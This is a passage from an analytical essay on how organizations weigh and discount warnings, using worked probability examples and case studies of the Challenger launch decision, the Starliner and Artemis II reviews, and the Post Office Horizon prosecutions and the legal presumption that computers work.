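Another sign is whether the discount shrinks as evidence about the individual comes in. Suppose a manager expects warnings from contractors to be right 20% of the time and warnings from permanent staff 50% of the time, and gives each expectation about as much weight as ten past cases. A contractor and a staff member then each give ten warnings, of which eight prove correct. The manager should now expect the contractor's next warning to be right 50% of the time and the staff member's 65%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 15. After forty warnings each, with the same success rate, the gap should be 6 points. A manager whose gap is still 30 points is failing to learn from the evidence, as Solomon did at university.

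This only works if somebody checks the contractor's warnings. If the manager drops them all because contractors are usually wrong, no evidence against that view will ever turn up, and the manager can truthfully say that nothing has contradicted it. Lackey's point about the evidence that people should have applies in practice here. An organization that discounts a group can find out whether it is right by investigating a random sample of the warnings it would otherwise drop, and until it does, it doesn't know whether its discount is fair.

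Prejudice can work by changing the criteria, as it did in the admissions experiment, so the organization should also decide what it will accept as good evidence before it knows who is speaking. Anonymous reports have a similar effect, but they hide the speaker's expertise as well as their identity, and the hearer can't easily follow Carmona's advice to go back and question the speaker.

Even a discount that passes all these tests seldom justifies ignoring a warning. In the earlier example, suppose a hearer fairly cuts an engineer's likelihood ratio from 20 to 5 because the engineer is speaking a little outside their field. The probability of the hazard is still 4.8%, more than twice the threshold for a check.

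## Challenger and the question of who must prove what

The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had better credentials than most people who warn about technology risks. They worked on the parts they were worried about, and the managers who heard them knew it. They still lost the argument. Two of them later testified that during the evening they came to be asked to show that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show that a launch was safe.

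The shuttle's two booster rockets were stacks of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and if both failed, burning gas could escape and destroy the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, the company in Utah that built the boosters, had found scorched or eroded rings after several flights. In January 1985, after record cold in Florida had chilled the rings to about 53°F (12°C), hot gas got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was 26°F (−3°C).

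### The evening of 27 January 1986

NASA cleared each flight through a chain of reviews. Contractors certified their parts to project managers at NASA's centres, who reported to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston. Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters, and Lawrence Mulloy ran the booster project there under Stanley Reinartz. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, later questioned most of the main participants about what they had said and heard.

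In the first teleconference, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol raised concerns about the cold and suggested waiting to launch until at least noon the next day. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, took this as a recommendation to delay and urged him to warn Aldrich, but Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised some questions that the right people should look into.

The second teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, explained that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to fill the gap in the joint. Someone asked him to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, then gave the company's recommendation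 not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the coldest on any earlier flight.

Mulloy objected that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature rule for the joints, and that a limit of 53°F might rule out launches until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, declined to recommend a launch and then asked to leave the call for five minutes.

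The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, but both gave up when they saw they were not persuading them. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other vice president then decided among themselves. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as any had yet lost and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster rejoined the call and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

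Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in heavy seas, but did not mention the seals. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to pass the concern upward was his. Mulloy defended the silence by saying that his level of management had resolved the issue and that no launch rule had been broken. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection, and Thomas said he would have stopped the launch if he had.

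### Six waivers and a closed file

Aldrich and Moore had been missing information about the seals for at least a year. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that the first ring in one booster's nozzle joint had never sealed and that gas had begun to eat into the second. Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, which barred further flights until engineers had solved the problem or given good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger. He had the authority to do so, but NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level. The Rogers Commission found that Moore, Aldrich and Thomas had known of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the erosion, but the Commission found no mention of it in the readiness papers for Challenger.

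Information about the effect of cold was lost in a similar way. In February 1985 Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made it more likely that gas would get past the rings. The next level up received this in an 18-page briefing. The Commission found that by the review for Moore's level, the briefing had been reduced to a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and omitted temperature. This is credibility attenuation, although it did not require anyone to disbelieve anyone else.

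In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave officials at headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and advised them that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought the history alone should have prompted repairs before the next flight. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more, and Thiokol requested closure of this one while its own engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

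### Proving it safe and proving it unsafe

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The managers could not find such proof and changed their recommendation. Boisjoly recalled a colleague saying that the engineers had to prove the danger beyond a shadow of a doubt.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is incomplete. Nobody had fired a booster in such cold, so nobody could say with confidence what the seals would do. That uncertainty is a reason to wait if managers must prove that a launch is safe, but a reason to launch if engineers must prove that it is unsafe. Shifting the burden can therefore reverse the decision even if the facts and everyone's opinion of the engineers stay the same.

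In the threshold formula, the rule sets how high the probability of disaster must be before anyone stops. This example keeps the earlier 2% threshold and assumes that "proof" of danger means being 95% sure.

| Probability of disaster, given the evidence | Managers must prove it safe (stop above 2%) | Engineers must prove it unsafe (stop above 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch | Launch |
| 10% | Stop | Launch |
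| 50% | Stop | Launch |
| 97% | Stop | Stop |

The two rules give different answers when the probability of failure is between 2% and 95%, which is where most warnings about new hazards fall. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if a delay is 95% as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Nobody on the call would have said that, but Lund believed he had to prove the motor would fail, which had much the same effect as a 95% threshold.

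No engineer could have honestly met that demand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that five of the joints had held even on the flight that killed the crew, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

The rule also affects who has a reason to gather data. Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young (2002) report that in September 1985 the engineers asked for the air temperatures at past launches, along with much else, and received none of it. They also asked for tests of the putty that protected the rings, which nobody approved. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's ignition system, opened a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays to the team working on the seals. When warners must prove the danger, managers who neglect such requests are better placed to win the argument later.

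Participants disagree about whether the burden of proof shifted. Robison and colleagues quote Russell, who thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Hardy, who said nobody in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk to save a few hours. Hardy's remark is compatible with a shift, because managers who think the engineers haven't shown any added risk won't believe they are accepting any. Lund's testimony is stronger evidence because he was explaining his own change of mind, though he may also have wanted to justify approving a fatal launch.

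The same thing happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure a safe flight because it did not know where the ice would go. NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous but concluded that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe".

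Requiring managers to prove safety has a drawback too. Somebody can always name a test that nobody has run, so a strict version of the rule would let any objector ground any flight. Mulloy had a fair complaint, because the engineers were considering a delay of a few hours, while he was considering a new rule, proposed the night before a flight, that would apply to every winter launch.

McDonald's argument that night suggests a way to limit the burden of proof. He could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much fuel hardly cools in a few hours even in extreme cold. In his view, managers who want to launch outside the tested range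 must show that it is safe, while someone who objects to a launch within the range needs evidence of danger. Under this rule, a missing test doesn't stop everything, provided that people agree on the range in advance.

### What the flight record could show

The engineers had some evidence about temperature, though they had not put it together. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. The undamaged flights were all at 66°F or warmer. Of the 20 flights in that range, 3 had damage, compared with all 4 of the flights at 63°F or colder. If cold made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data.

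In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from 23 of the 24 earlier launches to fit a curve relating the temperature of the joint to the chance of damage. They combined it with estimates of how damage leads to disaster. They put the probability of a catastrophic failure of the joint seals at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature at launch. Waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. On those figures, postponing the launch was worthwhile if it cost less than about a ninth of what the accident cost.

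Their estimate is very uncertain. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so they had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest launch. Hoadley, Lavine and Dalal returned to this problem in *Problems in Extrapolation Illustrated With Space Shuttle O-Ring Data* (1991). In a student exercise with the same data, Jackson calculated a 95% confidence interval of 12.6% to 97.4% for the chance of damage to a single ring at 36°F. Damage to one ring is much less serious than the loss of a shuttle, so this range can't be compared with the 13%, but its width gives an idea of how little the flight record could show about the risk in the cold. Even so, the low end is too high to reassure anyone who wants to launch.

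Edward Tufte, who writes about chart design, blamed the engineers for failing to make this case. In his book *Visual Explanations* he argued that none of the 13 charts they sent to NASA compared temperature with damage across all the flights, and that if they had sent a single scatterplot, "no one would have dared" to launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers lacked the data for such a plot. They had calculated ring temperatures for only two of the flights with damage, and Tufte's plot mixes ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ widely. On the January 1985 flight, the air was at 64°F and the rings at 53°F.

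They also say that Tufte plotted the wrong effect. He scored overall damage to the rings, whereas the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. The strongest evidence for that fear was the grease. On the 53°F flight it was jet black over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around the joints, and on the 75°F flight it was light grey over 30 to 40 degrees. Thompson also squeezed rings between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes.

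Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in that paper, and its account of the data doesn't match everyone else's. In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints the introduction to the 1989 paper by Dalal and colleagues, which describes a plot of all seven damaged flights by joint temperature as important to that night's discussion. If so, someone on the call had more than two temperatures. Cherry also wonders whether the damaged flights alone would have revealed the trend if the 75°F flight had damaged one ring instead of two.

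A better chart might have helped during the half hour off the line, because Hardy had said he would not overrule Thiokol and only four managers there needed persuading. But Tufte's claim that it would certainly have stopped the launch is too strong. The best later analysis of the record puts the risk at 13% or somewhat more, which would not have satisfied managers looking for proof that the motor would fail. The chart would have worked only if it had also led them to ask how much risk was too much.

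### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) traces the decision to what she calls the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat departures from a standard as normal. She doubts that the events of that evening determined it. As she explains in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers would find damage, work out what had gone wrong and fix it. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

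Feynman had compared this to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the player bolder, but Vaughan disagrees. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly, a process she calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment". PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) notes that she also blames the way knowledge was scattered among groups that kept it to themselves.

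Much in the Commission's own record supports her. The designers had expected no erosion. By 1984 Marshall was telling headquarters that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches and that tests had shown it would still seal after losing 0.095, a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that this cast doubt on the analysis for every joint. Mulloy answered that the ring had been faulty from the start and that the leak check had missed the fault because the putty held the air in. NASA therefore raised the pressure of the check. Higher-pressure checks also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. As the pressure rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joint rose from 12% to 56% to 88%.

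The engineers also took part in this. In its report on the January 1985 flight, Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable, and McDonald himself signed the request to close the problem seven weeks before he argued against the launch. On Vaughan's account, nobody needed to shift the burden of proof on the night before the launch, because years of agreeing that damaged rings were acceptable had already made flying the default. The engineers were asking colleagues to abandon a judgement they had all helped to make.

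Her account is less convincing about the second ring. Marshall had accepted in 1982 that it was not a reliable backup, but Thiokol and Marshall went on citing it as one, including in the managers' case for launching Challenger. That is hard to describe as careful analysis that drifted by small steps. The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the managers ignored what they knew, NASA needed other managers or stricter rules for them, but if everyone had sincerely come to accept the damage, it needed outsiders to look again at what insiders had stopped noticing.

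### Whether the engineers suffered an injustice

Fricker's central kind of testimonial injustice requires prejudice about the speaker's identity, and the Challenger case shows little sign of it. Hardy treated Thiokol's advice as decisive, and Boisjoly told the Commission that managers had every right to take an engineer's input and then decide.

Mason's remark about hats is the best evidence that role mattered. Vanessa Bentley, in *Engineers, Expertise, and Organizations* on the Blog of the APA, reads it as a conflict between one person's duties, since Lund owed the public an engineer's judgement and the company a manager's. Mason told Lund to stop basing the decision on his engineering, not that the engineering was wrong, so he could believe an expert completely and still set the expert's warning aside.

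The demand for numbers was less even-handed. Boisjoly had to quantify his fear, and because he could not, his photographs counted for little. Mulloy's side relied on two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed, but those tests used a device that was not a real joint. Nobody asked Mulloy how likely the seals were to hold at 26°F. The warning may have been discounted no more than it deserved, but the reassurance received a credibility excess because it did not have to meet the same standard.

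The procedure then hid the remaining disagreement. Schaupp (2018) argues in *Consensus and Dissent in the Challenger Disaster* that a group can appear to reach consensus while substantial dissent remains. By the time Reinartz asked for objections, the engineers in Utah had already lost the argument with their own managers, and Boisjoly saw no point in going on. Asking each engineer by name would have taken Reinartz a few minutes. Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard the next morning that Thiokol and Marshall had agreed. He told the Commission that he would have objected had he known that almost all the engineers were opposed.

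### Starliner, Artemis II and the trouble with safe landings

Forty years after Challenger, NASA again criticised its own treatment of dissent. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, on a test flight planned to last 8 to 14 days, and lost some of its ability to manoeuvre on the way. NASA brought it back empty in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. When NASA released the investigators' report in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, declared the flight a Type A mishap, the most serious class. He said NASA had let its wish to have two companies that could carry crews influence engineering decisions.

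The investigators also described how people had argued about the astronauts' return. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* lists yelling in meetings, people berating safety engineers on muted microphones, and a climate in which dissenting views were ignored. According to Scientific American, staff outside Boeing and NASA's commercial crew programme felt excluded, and Isaacman blamed some leaders' focus on proving that Starliner was fit to fly. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, sees the same difficulties with dissent that he and his colleagues found when they studied the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia.

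Isaacman's complaint complicates the lesson of Challenger. The engineers of 1986 thought managers ought to prove that a spacecraft was fit to fly. But managers who want a flight to go ahead can treat that proof as a goal and collect whatever evidence supports it. The burden of proof restrains them only if someone with no stake in the flight judges whether they have met it.

The cautious side won the argument over Starliner, and the empty capsule then landed safely. Someone judging by the outcome would conclude that the astronauts could have ridden home in it and that the doubters were wrong.

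The same question arose over Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972. The Orion capsule's heat shield had shed charred material on an uncrewed flight in 2022, and critics argued that NASA should not fly a crew with the same design. In January 2026 they got a formal review, which the Challenger engineers never had. NASA rejected their argument, and the capsule landed safely in April.

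A safe landing is weak evidence about who was right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the critics put the chance of disaster at 10% and NASA put it at 0.1%. A safe landing then has a probability of 90% on the critics' view and 99.9% on NASA's. An observer who began by thinking the two views equally plausible should give the critics' view a 47% chance after one safe landing. It would take 29 safe landings in a row to make the odds against the critics' view 20 to 1. A single disaster would be much stronger evidence, because it is a hundred times as likely on the critics' view as on NASA's.

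Even if every shuttle flight before Challenger's last had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been more than a one-in-three chance that all 24 would be safe. If the risk from the seals on 28 January was about 13%, they would have held about seven times in eight. Had they held, Boisjoly's warning would have been just as sound, but his managers would have remembered him for nearly cancelling a launch unnecessarily.

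The ice that morning is a real example. The Commission found that the ice played no part in the accident, so Rockwell's fear did not come true. It still called the decision to launch questionable because it judged the officials on what they could have known at the time, and they had not known what the ice would do.

Damage to a returned vehicle is usually better evidence of risk than the fact that it returned. The shuttle's boosters came back from safe flights with blackened grease and thinned O-rings. Engineers can examine a recovered heat shield in the same way. If NASA and its critics had each written down beforehand how much damage they expected, one flight could help settle the disagreement.

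## Horizon and the trust placed in computer records

Unlike the Challenger engineers, who argued with managers who knew their work, people who warned that the Post Office's Horizon system was producing false losses had to dispute computer records. They complained to the Post Office, which could prosecute them over the same figures.

Sub-postmasters run most British post offices as sole traders, usually inside a shop, under contract with the government-owned Post Office. In 1999 the Post Office was about to move the accounts of some 17,000 such branches from paper to computer. The new system, Horizon, came out of a failed project to pay state benefits through post offices. Marshall (2022), a barrister who represented some of the people the Post Office prosecuted, writes in *Scandal at the Post Office* that the project wasted about £720 million. He also writes that ministers told a parliamentary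 committee in 1999 that Horizon had not been tested enough.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams says the installation of Horizon began in about September 1999 and ended in early 2002. ICL Pathway, part of the Japanese technology group Fujitsu, built the first version. Fujitsu replaced it in 2010 and again in 2017, and branches still use the 2017 version with some changes.

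### How a software fault became a debt

Staff entered every deposit, withdrawal and sale into Horizon, which calculated how much cash the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's total. Suppose a branch starts the week with £10,000, takes £3,000 in deposits and pays out £2,000, leaving £11,000. If Horizon records one £500 deposit twice, its total rises to £11,500 and the branch seems to be £500 short. No cash is missing, but the shortfall would look the same if somebody had taken £500.

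Faults in Horizon could make a branch appear to be missing money. In 2015 a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland was sending £8,000 to a smaller outlet when the screen froze, and the operator kept pressing the key. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the outlet appeared to be £24,000 short.

The standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for any loss caused by their own carelessness or error, and for any loss their assistants caused. They had to repay the money without delay. As written, the clause required a real loss and someone at fault, but the Post Office treated a shortfall on Horizon as proof of both. Williams found that the Post Office had relied on Horizon data to hold sub-postmasters liable since the system was introduced, and had insisted each time that the loss was real.

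A sub-postmaster who could not explain a shortfall could pay it from savings. Some instead declared that the cash matched so that they could open the next morning, which was the offence of false accounting. The Post Office often charged them with theft as well. Williams has little doubt that many lawyers advised their clients to plead guilty to false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably have sent them straight to prison. An innocent person facing that choice has almost as much reason to plead guilty as a thief does, so a guilty plea is only weak evidence of guilt. Yet each plea added to the list of apparently dishonest sub-postmasters, which made the next one who complained harder to believe.

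Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence that included Horizon data. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. About 10,000 people were eligible for financial redress by mid-2025, and he expected at least hundreds more. Families told the Post Office or the press that 13 people had taken their own lives because of Horizon shortfalls. Williams could not make a definitive finding about those deaths, but did not rule out the connection.

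Williams found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the roll-out that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or at the very least should have known that the first version could make such errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams has kept the detailed evidence for these findings for later volumes. In July 2026 he wrote, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that five more volumes would appear together and were still some months away, partly because the people he criticises have a right to respond first. By mid-November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume. Until the others appear, there is no official account of which individuals knew about the errors and which only should have known.

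### Telling complainants that they were the only ones

Sub-postmasters began to complain almost as soon as Horizon reached their branches. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, told the Inquiry that a Post Office official had said she was the only one with a problem. She said she began to feel she was going mad and "just thought it was me."

Researchers at the University of Bath analysed hundreds of transcripts from the Inquiry and interviewed sub-postmasters across the country to find out why so few victims had spoken out. They identified four barriers. Managers isolated people by claiming that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office denied them the data they needed to defend themselves, which made fighting back seem futile. The Post Office's reputation, and managers who did not welcome questions, also discouraged people from speaking out. Neighbours turned on them too,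 and inquiry statements describe locals spitting on, shouting at and shunning some of them.

The study is still under way. It draws on the accounts of Inquiry witnesses, who did eventually speak, often about events many years earlier. The Post Office did not challenge their evidence about the effect on their lives. Their accounts are good evidence that these barriers existed, but they cannot show how many people each barrier kept silent, or whether removing one of them would have been enough.

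Isolation also affects how probable a fault seems. In the earlier example, the prior probability that Horizon is creating false shortfalls is 1%, and a check is worthwhile above 2%. One complaint is weak evidence, because a thief would blame the computer too. If a complaint is only twice as likely when the fault is real (a likelihood ratio of 2), each independent complaint doubles the odds of a fault.

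| Complaints considered together | Odds of a fault | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 99 | 1.98% | Close |
| 2 | 4 to 99 | 3.9% | Investigate |
| 5 | 32 to 99 | 24% | Investigate |
| 10 | 1,024 to 99 | 91% | Investigate |

A help desk that handles ten such complaints separately closes all ten. Each decision is correct on the evidence in its own file, and no member of staff has been prejudiced or careless. The mistake is that nobody looks at the ten files together.

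The ratios can be multiplied only if the complaints are independent, meaning that, whether or not the fault exists, one person's complaint does not make another's more likely. If the second sub-postmaster complains only because he has read about the first, and would have done so with or without a fault, his complaint has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 1.98%. Complaints can also share an innocent cause, such as a trainer who taught several people the same wrong procedure. Usually the complaints are partly independent, and the second has a ratio between 1 and 2. Here a ratio slightly above 1 would change the decision, because 1.98% is so close to the threshold. If the threshold were 3%, the second complaint would need a ratio above about 1.5.

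The early complaints about Horizon were the closest to independent, and so the most valuable to anyone collecting them, because people who believed they were alone could not have been copying one another. Once newspapers had reported the story, a thief could also blame Horizon, so a new complaint was weaker evidence. In the early years only the Post Office could have counted the complaints, but it told the people making them that there were no others.

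Judging complaints across a whole network also requires an estimate of how many a sound system would attract. Suppose a sound system attracts 10 a year and a faulty one 20, and that complaints arrive independently. Twenty complaints in a year then raise the probability of a fault from 1% to about 32%, while ten lower it to about 0.05%, because a faulty system should have produced more. This calculation treats a low number of complaints as evidence that the system is sound, which is reasonable only if people with a problem would normally report it. If managers have persuaded them that the fault is their own, a low number is very little evidence that the system works.

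### Records in the hands of the accuser

In 2001 Tracy Felstead had recently left school and was proud of her Post Office job when Horizon showed a shortfall of £11,500 at her till. As Marshall tells it, investigators interviewed her at a police station and asked, "can you demonstrate how you did not steal the money?" Felstead had to show that something had not happened, which is harder than showing that a launch was unsafe, as Challenger's engineers had to do.

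Tracy Felstead could have challenged the shortfall only with the electronic records behind it. Her expert witness asked for them, but the Post Office and Fujitsu objected to the cost. The trial went ahead without the records or the expert, and in April 2002 the jury convicted her of theft, at the age of 19. The judge invited her to apologise, and when she refused he sent her to a young offenders' institution. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in April 2021 because the Post Office had denied her a fair trial by not giving her the electronic evidence.

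A defendant's failure to offer evidence of a software fault counts against her only if she could have looked for one. Suppose an expert with the full records would find a fault four times in five where one existed, and would never find one where it did not. If that expert searches and finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for a fault is 0.2, which is substantial evidence against the defendant's story. If nobody is allowed to search, nobody will find a fault even if one exists, so the ratio is 1. Felstead's inability to show a fault in Horizon should therefore not have increased the jury's confidence in it.

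The party that runs a computer system has a weak excuse if it withholds records because of cost. It can search the system far more cheaply than an outsider can, and it decides how to store the records. If a court lets that party win when records are missing, the party has no reason to keep them in a form that anyone can check.

### What the Post Office's reputation was worth

The Post Office had a long-standing public status, and in some villages it was the only place to get cash. In England and Wales it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. People who would have questioned an unknown company's accounts had few doubts about the Post Office's. This credibility excess extended to its computer system, Horizon. Grace Augustine, one of the Bath researchers, says that staff "were quick to believe the computer and blame the user", which she calls automation bias.

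The Post Office also had good evidence in the sub-postmasters' favour, because it had checked their backgrounds and characters before appointing them. Augustine argues that so many carefully vetted people were highly unlikely to be criminals, and that the number of cases should have alarmed managers. Her argument is largely sound, though honest people do sometimes steal when their shops are failing, and the Post Office could reasonably have expected a few thefts every year. But a sudden increase just after a new accounting system was introduced should have led it to check the system.

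The Post Office also had a reason not to check, like the manager in the earlier example who loses by confirming a hazard. Admitting a fault in one branch's accounts would have put every conviction based on Horizon in doubt. By 2019 it was willing to spend more than £100 million defending a civil case that, according to Marshall, people on its side had expressly recognised as a threat to its whole way of operating.

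### The presumption that computers work

Parliament has changed the rule on computer evidence twice. Under the older common law, courts presumed that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it was not (Green, 2023, *Computer says guilty*). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 reversed this for computers by requiring the prosecution to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. The repeal took effect in 2000, just as Horizon was reaching the branches, and nothing replaced section 69. The UK government has since described the position as a rebuttable presumption that a computer was operating correctly.

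The old rule, section 69, had been easy to satisfy. In a shoplifting case in the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working. A prosecutor in 2002 could probably have found a Post Office employee to say the same of Horizon. The rule would have helped Felstead only if her judge had demanded stronger evidence.

Critics disagree about how far the presumption contributed to the convictions. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) states that the Post Office relied on it in its prosecutions. The journalist Nick Wallis, who has long covered the case, writes in *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* (Post Office Scandal) that to his knowledge nobody ever quoted it in a case against a sub-postmaster. Both can be right, because a presumption applies even when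 nobody mentions it. Prosecutors produced the printout, and the defendant then had to find something wrong with it. Marshall gives a simpler explanation, which is that lawyers and judges routinely treated Horizon documents as true statements of fact and never asked how anyone would establish that they were true.

The presumption also makes it easy to assume that a particular figure is right because the system is usually right. Suppose 17,000 branches balance their accounts weekly, or 884,000 times a year, and the software gets one balance in 100,000 badly wrong. That makes about 9 false shortfalls a year. If one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals each year, and each theft produces one shortfall, there are 17 real ones. Leaving honest mistakes aside, a computer that is right 99.999% of the time would cause about a third of the shortfalls that investigators see. These numbers are invented, but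 computer errors can account for a large share of apparent crimes whenever the crime is also rare.

There is a good case for keeping the presumption. Most digital evidence is uncontroversial, and a fraud trial may involve thousands of documents. According to National Technology's *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct*, the government has warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases down. Even the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, a leading critic, accepts that the presumption speeds up litigation. Requiring unnecessary proof wastes money, and the experience of section 69 suggests that such proof soon becomes a formality.

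Reformers have tried to keep most of the convenience of presuming that computers work properly. Baroness Kidron proposed removing the presumption in April 2024, and a minister who resisted a similar amendment that December had signed Kidron's while in opposition. The December amendment, from Lord Arbuthnot and others, would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court was satisfied that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that the system was reliable. To judge reliability, a court could consider how the operator fixed errors, who had access and whether outsiders had audited the system. If defendants dispute the computer evidence in 20 of every 1,000 cases, such a rule would require proof in those 20, whereas section 69 required it in all 1,000.

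In January 2025 the government opened a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. One peer called it "a backward step" because the reformers already had a proposal they thought would work. In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on another amendment, to the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that by the time the Lords debated the amendment in March, its supporters expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules and leave the presumption alone. One of them called what would remain an "absurdity". The bill became law on 8 May 2026. In September the government's website still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no outcome. According to the public record, the presumption was still the law in late 2026.

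In that debate Kidron asked how somebody could challenge a faulty record without access to the system that produced it, a problem that arises under any version of the rule. Arbuthnot's clause protects defendants only once they challenge a record, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty without doing so because they did not know that Horizon had faults. A requirement that the operator hand over its list of known faults before anyone enters a plea would have applied in their cases. The Post Office, as prosecutor, already had a duty to disclose material that would help the defence, and it broke the law by failing to do so. Changing the presumption would not have prevented that, though it might have led more defence lawyers to ask for the material.

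### How other people came to believe the complaints

Alan Bates began campaigning in 2003, after losing his branch in Wales. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters. Readers could now compare their accounts, though none of the seven had better evidence about Horizon's code than earlier complainants. Any sub-postmaster who saw the article also learned that the official line, that they were the only one having problems, was false. That November the campaigners formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. The Post Office continued to deny that there was a problem.

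Members of Parliament then pressed the Post Office, which in 2012 brought in Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants. Unlike the magazine, Second Sight had some access to the Post Office's own records. Its interim report in July 2013 found no evidence so far of system-wide problems, which the Post Office could quote in its defence. But it also disclosed that two defects had affected 76 branches, so nobody could honestly claim any longer that Horizon never produced wrong balances. The Post Office stopped prosecuting people on Horizon evidence that autumn, which suggests that somebody there had accepted this. According to Marshall, the Post Office knew by 2013 at the latest that many convictions might be unsafe, and went on withholding evidence from the people convicted.

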